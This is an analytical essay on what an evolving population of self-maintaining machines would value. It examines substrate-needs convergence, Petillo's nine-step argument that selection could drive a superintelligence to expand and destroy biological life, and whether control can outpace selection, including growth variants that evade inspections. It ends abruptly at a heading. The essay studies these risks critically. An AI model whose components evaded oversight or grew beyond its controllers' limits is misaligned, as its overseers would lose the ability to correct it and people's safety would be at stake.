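# What a population of machines would value, and what would motivate its members

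## What is an artificial population, and what would it mean for it to have values?

An artificial population is a set of machines, programs or machine parts that multiply by copying or manufacture, vary, and differ in how long they last and how widely they spread. People still design, pay for and switch off today's machines. Writers on artificial life, evolution and AI safety have asked what would count as valuable, and what individual machines would want, if machinery came to maintain, produce and improve itself. The subject draws on evolutionary biology to explain how some variants replace others, and on philosophy to explain what it takes for a thing to have a good of its own, or a motive.

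Suppose robots replace failed processors and cooling pumps in data centres. The data centres compute designs and schedules for factories, which make processors, pumps and more robots. Robots also run the mines and solar farms that supply the system. As long as people buy what the system produces, an economist can value a repair robot by what it adds to the goods they pay for. If people stop buying and the robots go on replacing pumps, a useful repair still seems different from a useless one, since without pumps the processors overheat and the factories stop. But it is no longer obvious to whom, or to what, the repair is useful.

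### Where one machine ends

To say what an artificial population is, we have to identify its members, which is harder for machines than for animals. A robot can get a new arm one year and new batteries the next, until none of its original parts remain. Other robots can also add parts it never had, so its size has no obvious upper limit. Its control program can run on a thousand other robots at the same time, and a data centre can send all of them an improved version in minutes. Hardware spreads only as fast as mining, smelting and assembly allow. Code and hardware also affect each other's spread. A successful program can lead factories to build more of the hardware it runs on, and a cheap, plentiful processor can help spread any code that fits it.

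*Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2009) discusses a biological version of this problem at length. It starts from an everyday account of reproduction, in which particular individuals produce a new individual of the same kind, as opposed to one individual growing. Quaking aspens make this distinction hard to draw because hundreds or thousands of what look like separate trees, scattered over many acres, can grow from a single root system. Whether the aspen has reproduced many times or grown into one very large individual depends on whether you count trunks or genetic individuals. Adding a new hall of racks to a data centre could likewise be counted as reproduction or growth.

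Parts of an organism can also reproduce on their own schedule. Mitochondria, which carry out respiration inside cells, descend from free-living bacteria and still multiply and die partly independently of the cell around them. A processor design or a piece of software is related to the machine that contains it in roughly the same way. Godfrey-Smith is permissive about what counts as reproduction. He holds that nature contains many processes that are more or less like it, and that the differences between them affect how evolution goes. On this view, robots, processor designs and programs can all be members of an artificial population, as long as anyone making a claim about the population specifies which of them they are counting.

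### What selection requires

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) gives the standard statement of what evolution needs, reducing Darwin's theory to three conditions. The members of a population must differ from one another (variation), offspring must resemble their parents more than they resemble other members (heredity), and some variants must leave more offspring than others (differing reproduction). This wording is closer to one Lewontin adopted later than to the 1970 version, which required fitness itself to be heritable. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) shows that this is not necessary. If tall individuals have more offspring and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller even if height brings no advantage from then on.

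The repair robots could easily meet these conditions. Some have better grippers than others, the factories build new robots from the design files of old ones, and some designs go into production more often.

Lewontin's conditions specify no mechanism of inheritance, so traits can be inherited through design files as well as genes. The conditions don't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria in a surplus of broth are already under selection if one divides faster. Godfrey-Smith adds that variation need not be random, so it can include changes that an engineer or a design program makes on purpose. He also says that biology has no theoretical use for a sharp line between natural and artificial selection. Selection, then, is the process by which variants that persist and spread more come to make up a larger share of a population, whether or not anyone intends it.

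RNA molecules have no goals, but they can undergo selection in the full sense, as one of Lewontin's examples shows. Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the raw materials of RNA with an enzyme that copies it, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced mutants. With a chemical present that hinders copying, the ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Over 41 minutes, with enough raw material, one ordinary molecule would become about a thousand, while one resistant molecule would become nearly one and a half million. Without the chemical, both types doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

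*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) argues that AI systems already form something like an evolving population. Lineages of models replicate when companies deploy them or train new models on their outputs, vary through training, and compete for computing power, capital and attention. Lo and Zhao point out that none of this requires an intention to reproduce. For now, it still depends on people to do most of the deploying.

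The RNA case also shows why fitness, which here means the rate at which a variant persists and multiplies, is always relative to an environment. This rate depends on how quickly individuals reproduce as well as how many offspring each leaves. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types whose members all split into two offspring, one type every day and the other every two days. After ten days, a single member of the faster type has become 1,024 and a single member of the slower type 32.

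The definition includes persistence because counting offspring works badly for things that mostly grow or last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* describes two alternatives that biologists and philosophers have developed for colonies, clones and mixed communities. Leigh Van Valen proposed measuring fitness by expansion in the control of energy, and Frédéric Bouchard by a lineage's propensity to persist. Either measure would work better than counting births for a data centre that adds halls but never produces anything like offspring. Godfrey-Smith, however, is inclined to treat the survival of some types and loss of others, without reproduction, as part of evolution by natural selection but not a complete case of it.

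An old objection to all of this is that it is circular. If the fittest are by definition those that spread, then "the fittest spread" is empty. Many philosophers reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that fitness is a disposition, like fragility. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and a robot design can be fit even if a flood destroys the one factory that makes it. This reply may answer the objection for biology, but a similar problem arises if we say that a machine population "values" growth. If valuing something only means having spread because of it, then Spiegelman's mutant RNA valued resistance to a chemical. Using the word this way is harmless as a figure of speech, but we learn nothing from it about what any machine is trying to do.

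Selection can also act at more than one level at once. Lewontin describes a mould in which a mutant particle inside the cell suppresses the normal kind and takes over, but moulds that carry only the mutant die. Selection among particles therefore favours the mutant, while selection among moulds opposes it. Similarly, a program that copied itself onto every processor in a data centre might outcompete other programs for a while, but leave no processor free to run the cooling that the data centre needs.

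### Four senses of "value"

Without a human customer to settle its meaning, "value" could mean at least four things. A single example, a repair robot that replaces pumps in a hot cooling hall, illustrates the differences.

One is what selection favoured in robots of this design. Perhaps sites with the design kept more of their processors running, and the factories built more robots of that design. In that case the design spread because it replaced pumps quickly. This is a fact about the lineage's history, and it is equally true of a robot that left the factory this morning and has never touched a pump.

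"Values" can also mean what is good for the robot. Heat ruins its seals, its joints wear down without lubrication, and a charged battery keeps it running. It is hard to say whether these things matter for the robot's own good or only for the convenience of whoever depends on it. One proposal is that only systems that continually make their own components (autopoiesis) have a good of their own.

A motive is a state inside an individual system that guides its choices. Suppose the robot's control program ranks possible actions by how many fault reports each would clear. Then the robot wants to clear fault reports, in a thin sense of "wants" that doesn't require feeling. An investigator could at best guess this from the robot's ancestry. To find out, they would have to read the program or watch what the robot does when circumstances change, for instance when it could clear a report without fixing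 the pump.

Last, the robot's output has an exchange value. If sites trade, an hour of pump replacement might fetch forty kilowatt-hours of electricity or a crate of bearings. That value depends on how many other robots offer the same work and how badly other sites need it, so it can change overnight even if the robot stays the same.

These four can all differ from one another. Suppose the robot comes in two designs. The gentle design works slowly and lasts ten years, and by the end its repairs have paid for six successors. The hard-driven design overheats its joints and fails after two years, by which time its repairs have paid for three. Both run the same control program, so both want to clear fault reports. Each gentle robot leaves twice as many successors as each hard-driven one. But after ten years, one gentle robot has turned into six, while one hard-driven robot has turned into 243,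 because its line triples every two years.

So selection favours a design with overheated joints. Overheated joints are bad for every robot that has them, and no robot in the story wants them or wants to avoid them, because the control program ranks actions by fault reports and nothing else. The exchange value moves separately again. If the site has work for only fifty robots, an hour of repair will buy less electricity than it used to, although each pump matters to the cooling exactly as much as before. (The glut would eventually slow the growth too, so the figure of 243 holds only while work and materials are plentiful.)

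The numbers are invented, and with a different set the gentle design could win. The example shows only that we can't infer one of the four from another without further argument. Anyone who moves from "this design spreads because it keeps the plant running" to "these robots want to keep the plant running" has to explain why selection would put that motive into the control program when a crude rule about fault reports has the same effect.

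### From Butler to Ellen

The question is older than computers. Samuel Butler obtained a copy of *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived in New Zealand, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of the period's ideas about machines and evolution. In June 1863 *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pseudonym Cellarius. Butler argued that "subservience to the use of man" has played the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants. He wrote that people keep and improve the machines that serve them, and that clocks may die out once everybody carries a watch.

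Butler also noticed that needing and wanting are different. His future machines need fuel, repair and human help in making their young, yet he credits them with the contentment of "a spirit that knows no wants". He touches on the puzzle about borders too, when he remarks that no machine dies in every part at once. He reasons that machines will probably treat people kindly because they depend on people for upkeep and reproduction. He grants that machines may one day reproduce without help, since machinery was already "employed in begetting machinery", but he thinks that day very remote. Yet he still calls for the destruction of every machine, arguing that people are becoming more subservient to machines day by day and that machines will in time hold the real supremacy over the world.

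More than a century later, Farmer and Belin (1990) predicted in *Artificial Life* that human-designed organisms able to reproduce and evolve would probably appear within fifty to a hundred years. They treated life as a pattern rather than a particular material object, because the body replaces most of its cells many times in a lifetime. This view fits machines with interchangeable parts fairly well. Their most concrete example came from a NASA study group, which had considered aluminium mines on the Moon that would copy themselves and make their own replacement parts. According to the study, 100 metric tons of equipment would be enough to start.

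Farmer and Belin also saw blueprints as a kind of genome. Cars "evolve" as people alter their blueprints, and Farmer and Belin expected machines to eventually take control of their own blueprints. Until then, people would determine the "form and innate drives" of artificial organisms. In the terms above, this is a claim about the organisms' initial motives. Farmer and Belin hoped that very great intelligence might bring enlightened behaviour once machines rewrote their own designs, but they described no mechanism that would produce it.

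Remmelt Ellen, a writer on AI safety, describes an economy in which machines exchange materials, energy and labour with one another and no human need underlies the trade. He asks, "What is of 'value' in the artificial population? What motivates them?" The two questions can have the same answer only if whatever selection favours in the population also determines what each machine pursues.

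## Why might upkeep, growth and capacity become what machines are directed at?

Ellen starts with what machines physically need to answer both questions. People need food, water, air and a tolerable climate, and he thinks those needs underlie the human economy however elaborate it becomes. A machine economy would likewise depend on electricity, refined materials, temperatures that chips can withstand, and plants that make new parts. He writes that "whatever supports their existence comes to be of value to the artificial population."

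Code and hardware affect their surroundings whenever they run, and some of these effects happen to bring in power, spare parts or cooling. Selection favours components with such effects, so after enough time most of the surviving code and hardware is there because it helped to meet the machinery's needs. The population then tends to turn its surroundings into a place where machine parts do well, even if no engineer or machine intended this.

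Ellen developed this idea with Forrest Landry, whom he calls his mentor, under the name substrate-needs convergence. (A substrate is the physical material a system is made of, such as the silicon and metal of a computer.) *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of forum essays on the theory, limits it to AI systems comprehensive enough to form fully self-sustaining machine ecosystems. This excludes today's data centres, because people build and repair them. The introduction also argues that biological life could not survive alongside such an ecosystem, however it was built, and that the only safe course is not to build one.

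Ellen chose the word "needs" deliberately. When a critic read him as saying that machines would have an incentive, and so a motive, to despoil the Earth, he objected that small dinosaurs with hair-like filaments on their front legs had no incentive to turn them into feathers, because they weren't planning to glide. In the discussion of his main essay, *The Control Problem*, he distinguishes robots deciding to make something, which is planning, from the physical effects of machine parts on the world, most of which the machines don't track. Substrate-needs convergence concerns only the effects. He also objects to paraphrases containing "in order to".

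This makes the theory more general, since it doesn't depend on what any machine is trying to do. It also means Ellen has answered only one of his two questions. We can use an account of which effects spread to predict what will become widespread in the population, but not to explain what motivates the individual machines.

### How upkeep turns into growth

Ellen sorts the effects that selection favours into three factors. Maintenance means continuing to exist, for instance by not breaking down or escaping deletion. Increase means more hardware or more running code, and capacity means being able to do more. He expects the three to reinforce one another, starting when people give machines the capacity to maintain their own parts.

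Suppose a hall holds 1,000 processors. Heat destroys 200 of them a year and a factory supplies 150, so the hall is slowly emptying. Engineers then give the repair robots the ability to spot a failing pump before it stops. This gain in capacity improves maintenance, and losses fall to 100 a year, or 10%. The hall now gains 50 processors a year, even though the factory's output hasn't changed. If the extra processors work on the factory's schedules and raise its output to 160, the hall gains 55 the year after. Some of the new computing time can also go into designing a pump that tolerates more heat, which raises capacity again.

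The engineers told the robots to replace pumps, although nobody told them to enlarge the hall. Growth came from better upkeep, because a system that replaces its parts slightly faster than it loses them is growing. This seems to me the most persuasive part of Ellen's account.

Any step in the chain can also fail. More processors draw more electricity and give off more heat, so if the solar farm can run only 1,100 of them, the rest stand idle. Ellen himself says that the three factors combine in increasingly complex and unpredictable ways. Runaway growth is therefore equally hard to predict and to rule out.

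### Labour in a machine economy

Ellen thinks machines would trade energy and materials for the same three kinds of labour that people do: physical, intellectual and reproductive. Electric robots would do the physical labour of moving things, and data centres would do the intellectual labour of processing information. Reproductive labour makes new members of the population. Accounts of the economy usually leave out human pregnancy and birth, but Ellen includes them because without them there would soon be nobody to do the other work.

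He expects machines to differ from us most in how they reproduce. Huge automated assembly lines, rather than individual robots, would make parts for machinery everywhere, some to replace worn parts and some to extend existing machinery. A new computer can also start with all the code that older ones have developed, whereas a child has to learn everything its parents knew because people don't pass on their ideas through conception. Selection could therefore act on what machines learn almost as soon as they learn it.

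The machines would have a reason to keep people around if people could supply any of this labour, but he concludes that they couldn't. Machines already do most heavy work, and robots can keep going for days in heat and pressure that would kill a person. In intellectual work, standardised chips exchange information at enormous speed, while people, as Ellen puts it, slowly twitch their fingers and vocal cords. He grants that brains use less energy than computers for the same processing, but thinks people may build enough power stations to make that advantage irrelevant. Reproductive labour involves making machine parts at temperatures and with chemicals that are deadly to humans, so people would have to stay away once they had built the first plants. He expects human-machine hybrids to lose out too, because their organic parts would hold back the machine parts.

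One reader doubted the point about hybrids, noting that engineers already combine different kinds of processor when a single kind would be simpler, and that some AIs might value experiences only a biological body can provide. The argument about labour also has a gap, because a worker who is worse at everything can still be worth having if they free a faster worker for something else. Ellen's conclusion follows only if keeping a person alive costs the machines more than the person's work brings in. That could well be true, since people need farmland and clean water and machines might have other uses for the land, but Ellen gives no figures for these costs.

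### Petillo's nine steps

The clearest statement of the whole theory is Will Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), which Ellen helped edit. Petillo tries to show that the argument is plausible and takes no position on whether it is true. He defines an artificial superintelligence as an AI powerful enough to shape world events and maintain itself. His nine steps are below, each with what would have to be true for it to hold.

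1. No system can completely sense, model and act on its environment. This holds as long as sensors are limited and models simplify, and few people would dispute it.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will have effects it cannot foresee. For this to matter, the machinery must go on changing, and some of the unforeseen effects must influence which parts last.
3. Some newly learned or assembled subsystems will act in more growth-oriented ways than the superintelligence intended. The variation could come from cosmic rays that flip bits, from code learned from new inputs, from changes in hardware or from old parts connected in new ways. It also has to be heritable. A program that hoards electricity but leaves no copies changes very little.
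4. Selection favours growth-oriented subsystems over those that serve the original goals. Petillo thinks this uncontroversial, but fitness depends on the environment, and the superintelligence is a large part of its subsystems' environment. If it deletes every program that spreads without permission, spreading without permission is a good way to die out. So this step holds only where control has already failed.
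5. Preserving the original goals takes more control than any system could have. To establish this, someone has to define control in a way that allows the two amounts to be compared, and then prove the inequality.
6. Subsystems that serve their own needs most efficiently gradually replace the rest. Selection has to keep pushing the same way for a long time, and selection at a higher level must not cancel it, as it would for a program that crowds out its own cooling.
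7. The physical needs of silicon machines and carbon-based life are incompatible. Petillo points to the deadly conditions in which factories make silicon wafers and to the harm industry already does to nature. But a plant can be lethal inside and harmless to the town next door, so the incompatibility has to hold for the planet as a whole. Ellen accepts that the theory would apply barely or not at all to bioengineered creatures.
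8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over biological life. They need this advantage in the places where the two actually compete, and one reader of *The Control Problem* pointed out that machines also have the rest of the solar system to work with.
9. The superintelligence therefore gives in to the pressure to expand and eventually destroys all biological life as a side effect, whatever values it started with. This takes all the earlier steps, and expansion must not level off first. Petillo replies that selection acts on every part of the system all the time, so it is for the sceptic to explain why any piece of the biosphere would stay off limits.

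Someone could accept the first six steps and reject the last three. They would then expect the machinery to come to serve its own upkeep and growth, but in a place or a way that left people alive. Only the first six steps matter for the question of what a machine population would value.

Petillo uses substrate-needs convergence to add a fifth requirement to the usual four for AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems goals compatible with human ones. The usual four are that people must find a way to instil goals, find acceptable goals, choose goals that suit humanity and not just the developers, and make sure that the systems in use are the safe ones. The fifth is that a system that starts out safe must stay safe at scale and over the long term.

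The steps apply even if there is only one superintelligence, because Petillo treats it as a population of components. One reader objected that natural selection requires competing agents, and a lone AI has no competitors. Ellen replied that selection also happens inside a single body, among cancer cells, viruses and stretches of DNA that copy themselves within a genome. He is right about this, and Lewontin's mould is another example. A sympathetic reader added that when cancer kills someone, it usually dies with them and other people live on. If a lone superintelligence died, no others would be left, so its defences would have to work every time, unless it had divided itself into compartments that could fail separately.

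### Can control keep up with selection?

Ellen and several readers of Petillo's summary agree that step 5 is the main crux. Petillo writes that proving it is "beyond the scope of this post". When a reader asked for a link to the proof, Ellen asked whether people would recognise one written in an unfamiliar analytical language, and said they would first have to understand the shape of the argument. For now, readers have only an informal case to assess.

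*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines a system as being in control if it can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and the goals of any subsystems must be sufficiently aligned with the system's own. Ellen describes control in much the same way, as a feedback loop between detection and correction. He adds that evolution also works through feedback, since a component whose effects help it last or multiply becomes more common. A control loop can handle only what its sensors detect, its models represent and its actuators can change, whereas selection can work through any physical effect, including those that nobody has noticed.

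Ellen thinks greater intelligence doesn't help, because it takes more components, and the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of components. Doubling the components from one thousand to two thousand raises the number of possible pairs from about half a million to about two million. As a system grew, it could therefore control a smaller share of its own effects.

Petillo illustrates the limits of prediction with two examples from physics. The molecules in a gas move chaotically, but their motions average out, so we can predict the pressure. When three bodies orbit one another, tiny measurement errors grow exponentially and ruin the forecast. If the world is more like the three bodies than the gas, a superintelligence cannot predict the results of its own actions.

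Both arguments show that prediction has limits, but controlling a system often takes much less than predicting it. A thermostat keeps a room at twenty degrees by measuring the temperature and correcting it, without forecasting the paths of air molecules. Mission controllers keep spacecraft on unstable orbits, under the pull of several bodies, by firing the thrusters briefly every few weeks. Something similar could work against selection. A growth-oriented variant might spread through any of many unforeseen effects, but the outcome will be more copies, longer-lived copies or greater use of power and materials. A superintelligence that counted copies and metered electricity might catch the variant without understanding how it spread.

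Imperfect inspections could also be enough to contain a growth variant. If the variant doubles between inspections and each inspection removes nine copies in ten, every round leaves only a fifth as many copies as the last. To spread, the variant would have to multiply more than tenfold between inspections. This calculation does not cover how fast growth variants might spread without policing.

Ellen's best answer is probably that selection also favors evasion. Copies that are harder to find tend to survive inspection, so their descendants will be harder to find too. Petillo mentions a more awkward case, in which a growth-oriented variant makes the whole system more robust, as healthy microbes do in a body, so there would be little reason to remove it. These are serious problems for anyone who wants to keep a machine population to its original goals, but their outcome depends on how fast inspection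 and evasion each improve. Step 5 is a stronger claim. Petillo describes the gap between necessary and possible control as a difference in kind, which no amount of effort or intelligence could close.

A persistent critic of Ellen's essays asked what makes it impossible for any mind in our world to keep its parts under control, when it is easy to imagine simple worlds in which an intelligent system does so. Ellen replied with the comparison between the two kinds of feedback, and said that a critic would first have to show that evolutionary pressures are simple enough for the machinery to model. This reverses the burden of proof, because someone who says that control must fail has to rule out every way it could succeed, while someone who says only that it might succeed doesn't have to show that it will. Ellen himself reported that another reader thought the claim that evolution would overwhelm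 any effort at control was "more asserted than proven".

### Error correction, repair and restraint

Most of the other objections give reasons to think that control could succeed in practice. One is that copying could be too accurate for selection to have much effect, since selection needs variation. Engineers can add redundant information to a message so that the receiver can detect and repair errors, and they can make the remaining error rate as low as they like. If one error got through in every 10²⁰ copies, and machines made a trillion copies a year, an error would get through about once in a hundred million years.

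Ellen answers that this result, from Claude Shannon's work on information theory, covers a single communication channel. Machines that learn change their own code on purpose, and machines that build hardware introduce small physical differences each time. A check that catches flipped bits will pass a malicious program if every bit arrives intact. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to freeze the whole system, since machinery must be able to change to adapt to new conditions. But the designers could still fix the part that specifies the goals and inspects everything else, and let the rest learn. Ellen would still worry that a fixed part can come to do something different when the parts around it change. Biologists call this exaptation when an evolved feature takes on a new function. This could happen to the inspecting part, but nothing he has written shows that it must.

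Another reader argued that small errors don't have to build up. People run complicated systems with very low failure rates by keeping backups and working well within safety margins, and a superintelligence should be better at this than we are. Ellen agrees that engineers can keep failure rates low in aircraft software, but points out that this software doesn't constantly rewrite itself. A defender of the theory brought up the Boeing airliner that lost a door in flight, even though controls had been tightened after two crashes of the same family of aircraft.

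The Boeing case shows that good controls sometimes fail, but not that failures accumulate, because one badly fitted door doesn't produce others. Ellen's better argument is that a growth-oriented fault does produce others. Ordinary faults are as likely to cancel as to add up, but selection pushes all the faults it favours in the same direction. So we can learn little from the safety record of aircraft about faults that multiply. The human immune system is a closer comparison, since it suppresses most but not all cells that turn cancerous. Petillo leaves open whether a superintelligence would do better than an immune system because it is intelligent, or worse because it is so large and complex.

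A third objection is that a real pressure does not always prevail. The critic who asked about simple worlds also asked why there are still cows in India. Hindus could have eaten them, but for thousands of years most have not. Perhaps an individual AI could have something like an instinct against pollution, and a civilisation of AIs could have a culture that forbids exploiting the biosphere, with many safeguards that would all have to fail at once. Ellen replied that a few thousand years is short in evolutionary terms, that cows and people need nearly the same environment, and that people benefit from keeping cows. He also thinks restraint among machines would have to be almost universal, because a small group that ignored it could keep growing. This assumes that the majority would not stop the group, but a culture that valued the biosphere might well enforce its rules. The Indian example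 does show that a custom can outlast an obvious material temptation for a hundred generations or more, though whether machines could go on caring about people under competition is a larger question.

Suppose instead that the superintelligence understands the theory and wants to keep people safe. One reader compared it to a villager who has been bitten by a werewolf and learns that he will kill everyone he loves at the next full moon. The villager would presumably stop himself while he still could. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) makes a related argument from economic theory. It considers an AI that wants only paperclips and could switch on another AI that is better at accumulating power. The new AI might seize the old one's resources, so the paperclip AI faces the same control problem as the humans who built it. If it understands this, it will not switch the new AI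 on.

Petillo thinks the answer depends on timing. A superintelligence still inside a laboratory might only have to persuade its operators that building it was a bad idea. One that already runs systems across the world could make things worse by shutting down, because the components hardest to switch off would remain. The paperclip AI also has an easier decision than Petillo's superintelligence because it knows exactly which rival it is declining to create, whereas the variants in step 3 are by definition unintended.

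The theory's nine steps also give no timescale. A reader suggested that if the proofs assume infinite time, everything possible will happen eventually and the result is not very informative. Petillo answered that the arguments he was summarising assume neither infinite time nor periods too long to matter, but he gave no estimate. A sympathetic reader thought the theory might be tolerable if the process were slow enough. The timescale matters because a machine population that drifted towards growth over fifty years would call for very different decisions from one that took fifty million.

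### Attempts at a proof

*Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* describes early work on a formal version, prompted by futures researcher Anders Sandberg, who suggested a toy model simple enough to analyse rigorously. The model represents both the AI and the system meant to keep it aligned as functions on strings of zeros and ones. The functions differ in circuit complexity, which is roughly how many elementary logical operations they take to compute, and in "hashiness", which is how thoroughly they mix up their input. With a very hashy function, changing one digit of the input can change the output in ways that are hard to trace. The aim is to find out when the alignment system can still keep the AI's output in line with what people want.

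A theorem about this model could give step 5 the precise definition of control it lacks. Someone would still have to show that real machinery resembles the very hashy functions. Engineers usually try to build the opposite, dividing systems into modules so that a change in one part doesn't scramble the others.

The organisers of the *Limits to Control Workshop*, held at the University of Louisville in June 2025, invited Sandberg, Landry and others to map what control of AI can and cannot achieve. Their reading list included a paper on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron, marked as forthcoming. Neither that paper nor any other proof of step 5 seems to have been published by October 2026. For now, the case for substrate-needs convergence consists of forum essays and the discussions beneath them. *Limits to Control*, a forum page that Ellen last edited in July 2025, lists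 impossibility theorems among what the field is "aiming to discover and verify". This is more modest than the claim in *Substrate Needs Convergence* that safe self-sufficient machinery is impossible in principle.

Lo and Zhao model a related case, in which compliant AI instances compete with self-directed ones while people can still restrict which of them replicate. Either kind can win. Even if people can tell the two apart perfectly, the compliant instances grow faster only if people can do enough without AI to impose effective penalties. Selection among people may not preserve that much independence, because the less often AI fails, the less people gain from being able to manage without it. The model doesn't cover machinery that has stopped needing people, so we can't use it to settle step 5. But in the model, whether control fails depends on a threshold, so failure isn't inevitable, and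 researchers could in principle find out which side of such a threshold a real population is on.

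## When is something good for a machine and not just for its owner?

Ellen counts power, cooling and spare parts as valuable to the machines because these supplies keep them going. Mechanics also say that oil changes are good for an engine, but Bruckner (2025), in *Welfare Subjects and Autopoiesis*, takes this as shorthand for saying that oil keeps the engine fit for the job people built it to do, which benefits those people. Most philosophers agree that an engine isn't a welfare subject, meaning something for which events can go well or badly. If a machine population is like an engine in this respect, cooling helps it persist without being good for it.

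Bruckner also distinguishes having an interest in something from taking an interest in it. You have an interest in the balance of your gut bacteria even if you have never heard of them. It is an open question whether a machine could have interests without being able to take an interest in anything. Most of the arguments about this come from environmental ethics, where philosophers first made them about trees and fungi.

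### Systems that make themselves

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production, for what distinguishes living things. A cell's chemical reactions make its membrane, and the membrane holds together the molecules that react. A car plant is allopoietic, because it makes something other than itself. Maturana and Varela at first denied that self-production gave organisms purposes. Varela later changed his mind, and in 2002 he and Andreas Weber argued that an organism has purposes because it must keep making itself to stay alive.

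Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, found a gap in this argument. Self-production either continues or stops, so by itself it might explain why death is bad for a bacterium, but not why being hungry is worse than being well fed. Di Paolo added adaptivity, the ability to detect that the limits of survival are getting closer and act before reaching them. For example, a bacterium changes direction when it finds less and less food, even though it could have survived for a while on its old course.

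Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio built a theory of biological function on similar foundations. Moosavi summarises it in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, where a part's function is what it does to maintain the system that in turn maintains it. For example, the heart pumps blood, which feeds the body's cells, including the heart's own. In *What is Agency?*, Virenque and Mossio (2023) treat an organism's continued existence as its intrinsic *telos*, an end that no one else has to give it.

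*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) applies this tradition to AI. An organism takes in energy and materials, uses them to build and repair itself, and expels the waste. Matter also flows through a river, but a river does nothing to refill itself in a drought, whereas a thirsty animal will walk a long way to water. Heylighen thinks value begins with this difference. Whatever helps the organism's fragile process continue is good for the organism, and whatever threatens it is bad.

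Heylighen argues that a language model has no process of self-production to protect. It is allopoietic, meaning that it produces answers for its users rather than parts for itself, and its goals come from their prompts. The model needs electricity to run, but staff and equipment maintain the supply, which plays no role in the model's decisions. He concludes that a language model's preferences are acquired and that it has no inherent values. His argument depends on how people run models today, and a model that managed its own power supply and ordered its own spare parts would be harder to classify.

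Bruckner argues that self-production is enough to give something a good of its own, even if it can't feel. He thinks this best explains why people and deer have a good of their own, and he finds the same kind of behaviour in plants. Bean plants grow thicker stems in windy places. A Venus flytrap closes only if something trips two triggers within twenty seconds, which saves it from wasting energy on false alarms. As far as anyone knows, a cherry tree doesn't respond to a chipmunk running past. Bruckner holds that these differences in response determine what matters to a plant.

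One difficulty is that many things keep themselves going. *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2022) points out that autocatalysis, in which a chemical reaction's products speed up the same reaction, fits the definitions without being alive. Critics have raised the same objection with flames and hurricanes. Moreno and Mossio therefore require a system to have distinct parts that each contribute to the whole, but Moosavi describes a counterexample from Justin Garson. A panic attack makes people watch their bodies for warning signs, which makes another attack more likely. They also avoid places where they might have learned that the sensations were harmless. Each mechanism helps panic disorder persist, yet nobody thinks therapy harms the disorder.

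Corti's *Organizational normativity and teleology* (2023) also criticises the claim that self-maintaining organisation gives us standards that don't depend on an observer. Moosavi objects that a contribution to the loop counts as beneficial only if we already assume that it is good for the loop to continue.

### What selection favoured

We might instead look to a thing's history to find what is good for it. Flowers make nectar because nectar drew pollinators to their ancestors, so attracting pollinators is what nectar is for. Basl and Sandler argue in *The good of non-sentient entities* that this kind of history gives an organism ends, and that whatever promotes those ends is good for it. In a more exact version, which Moosavi quotes from a later book by Basl, something is good for a non-sentient organism if and only if it promotes one of the organism's ends. The organism has an end if and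 only if there was selection for that end among its ancestors, at the level of individual organisms.

Basl and Sandler asked whether organisms that biologists design and build have a good of their own. Gary Varner, an earlier defender of the historical approach, counted only natural selection as a source of such a good. That would mean that acid harms an evolved plant but not an identical engineered one, and Basl and Sandler see no reason why origin should make this difference. But if a designer's choices also count, they count for wheelbarrows and cars too, since their makers picked each part for what it does. Basl and Sandler accept this result. They think it would be bad for our cars to rust even if people had died out.

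The obvious objection to saying that something is good for a car itself is that the car gets its purposes from its users. Basl and Sandler reply that alkaline soil is bad for blueberry bushes themselves, even though people bred them for their fruit. Moosavi thinks this reply misunderstands what it means to get a purpose from users. A car makes noise as well as carrying passengers, but only the carrying is its function, because only the carrying serves people. Similarly, a heart thumps as well as pumping, but only the pumping helps the animal. So when we say that something has a function, we already have a beneficiary in mind. For a car the beneficiary is us, whereas a blueberry bush's roots and leaves benefit the bush whether or not anyone eats the fruit.

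In *Against etiological function accounts of interests*, McShane (2019) attacks the link between history and benefit more directly. Suppose a plant's leaf pores evolved to release a lot of water, which kept it cool in a warm, moist climate. If the climate turns cool and dry, the pores still do what selection favoured them for, but the plant dries out. A defender could reply that selection also favoured staying alive, so the plant now has two conflicting ends. But then we need a way to rank them, and the history alone doesn't seem to provide one.

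The historical account also implies that nothing would be good for a flower that came into existence by pure chance, even if it matched an ordinary flower in every detail. Basl and Sandler accept this implication. *Biological Interests, Normative Functions, and Synthetic Biology* recommends basing interests on an organism's present organisation instead. Basl defended the historical account in reply, in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*.

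### Nothing is good for what cannot feel

According to Bruckner, the default position in the study of well-being is that only something that can feel has a good of its own. He names Peter Singer and Connie Rosati among its supporters. The position draws on Peter Railton's classic claim that what is good for a person must connect with what that person would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive. Anything else, Railton writes, would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". On this view, an oil change is not good for an engine itself, because the engine cannot mind whether it gets one.

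Bruckner's best argument against the experience view concerns people who feel nothing. Medicine can be good for someone in a coma, and a defender of the view can say this is because the patient may wake up. It is harder to explain why care is good for someone born with a disorder so severe that they will never feel anything. If the answer is that people normally develop feelings, then something other than actual feeling makes the care good for them. The defender could insist that nothing is good for this person, but many people would find that hard to accept.

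In *Agential value*, Delon argues that being an agent is enough to have a welfare, whether or not the agent can feel. Gwen Bradford, whose work Bruckner discusses, allows that a robot without consciousness might benefit from knowledge or satisfied desires, but thinks the benefit would be very small. If a repair robot ranks actions by how many fault reports they clear, and it counts as an agent, then clearing reports might be good for it on either view. Neither view would make the spread of its design good for it.

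### A thermostat, a language model and a factory

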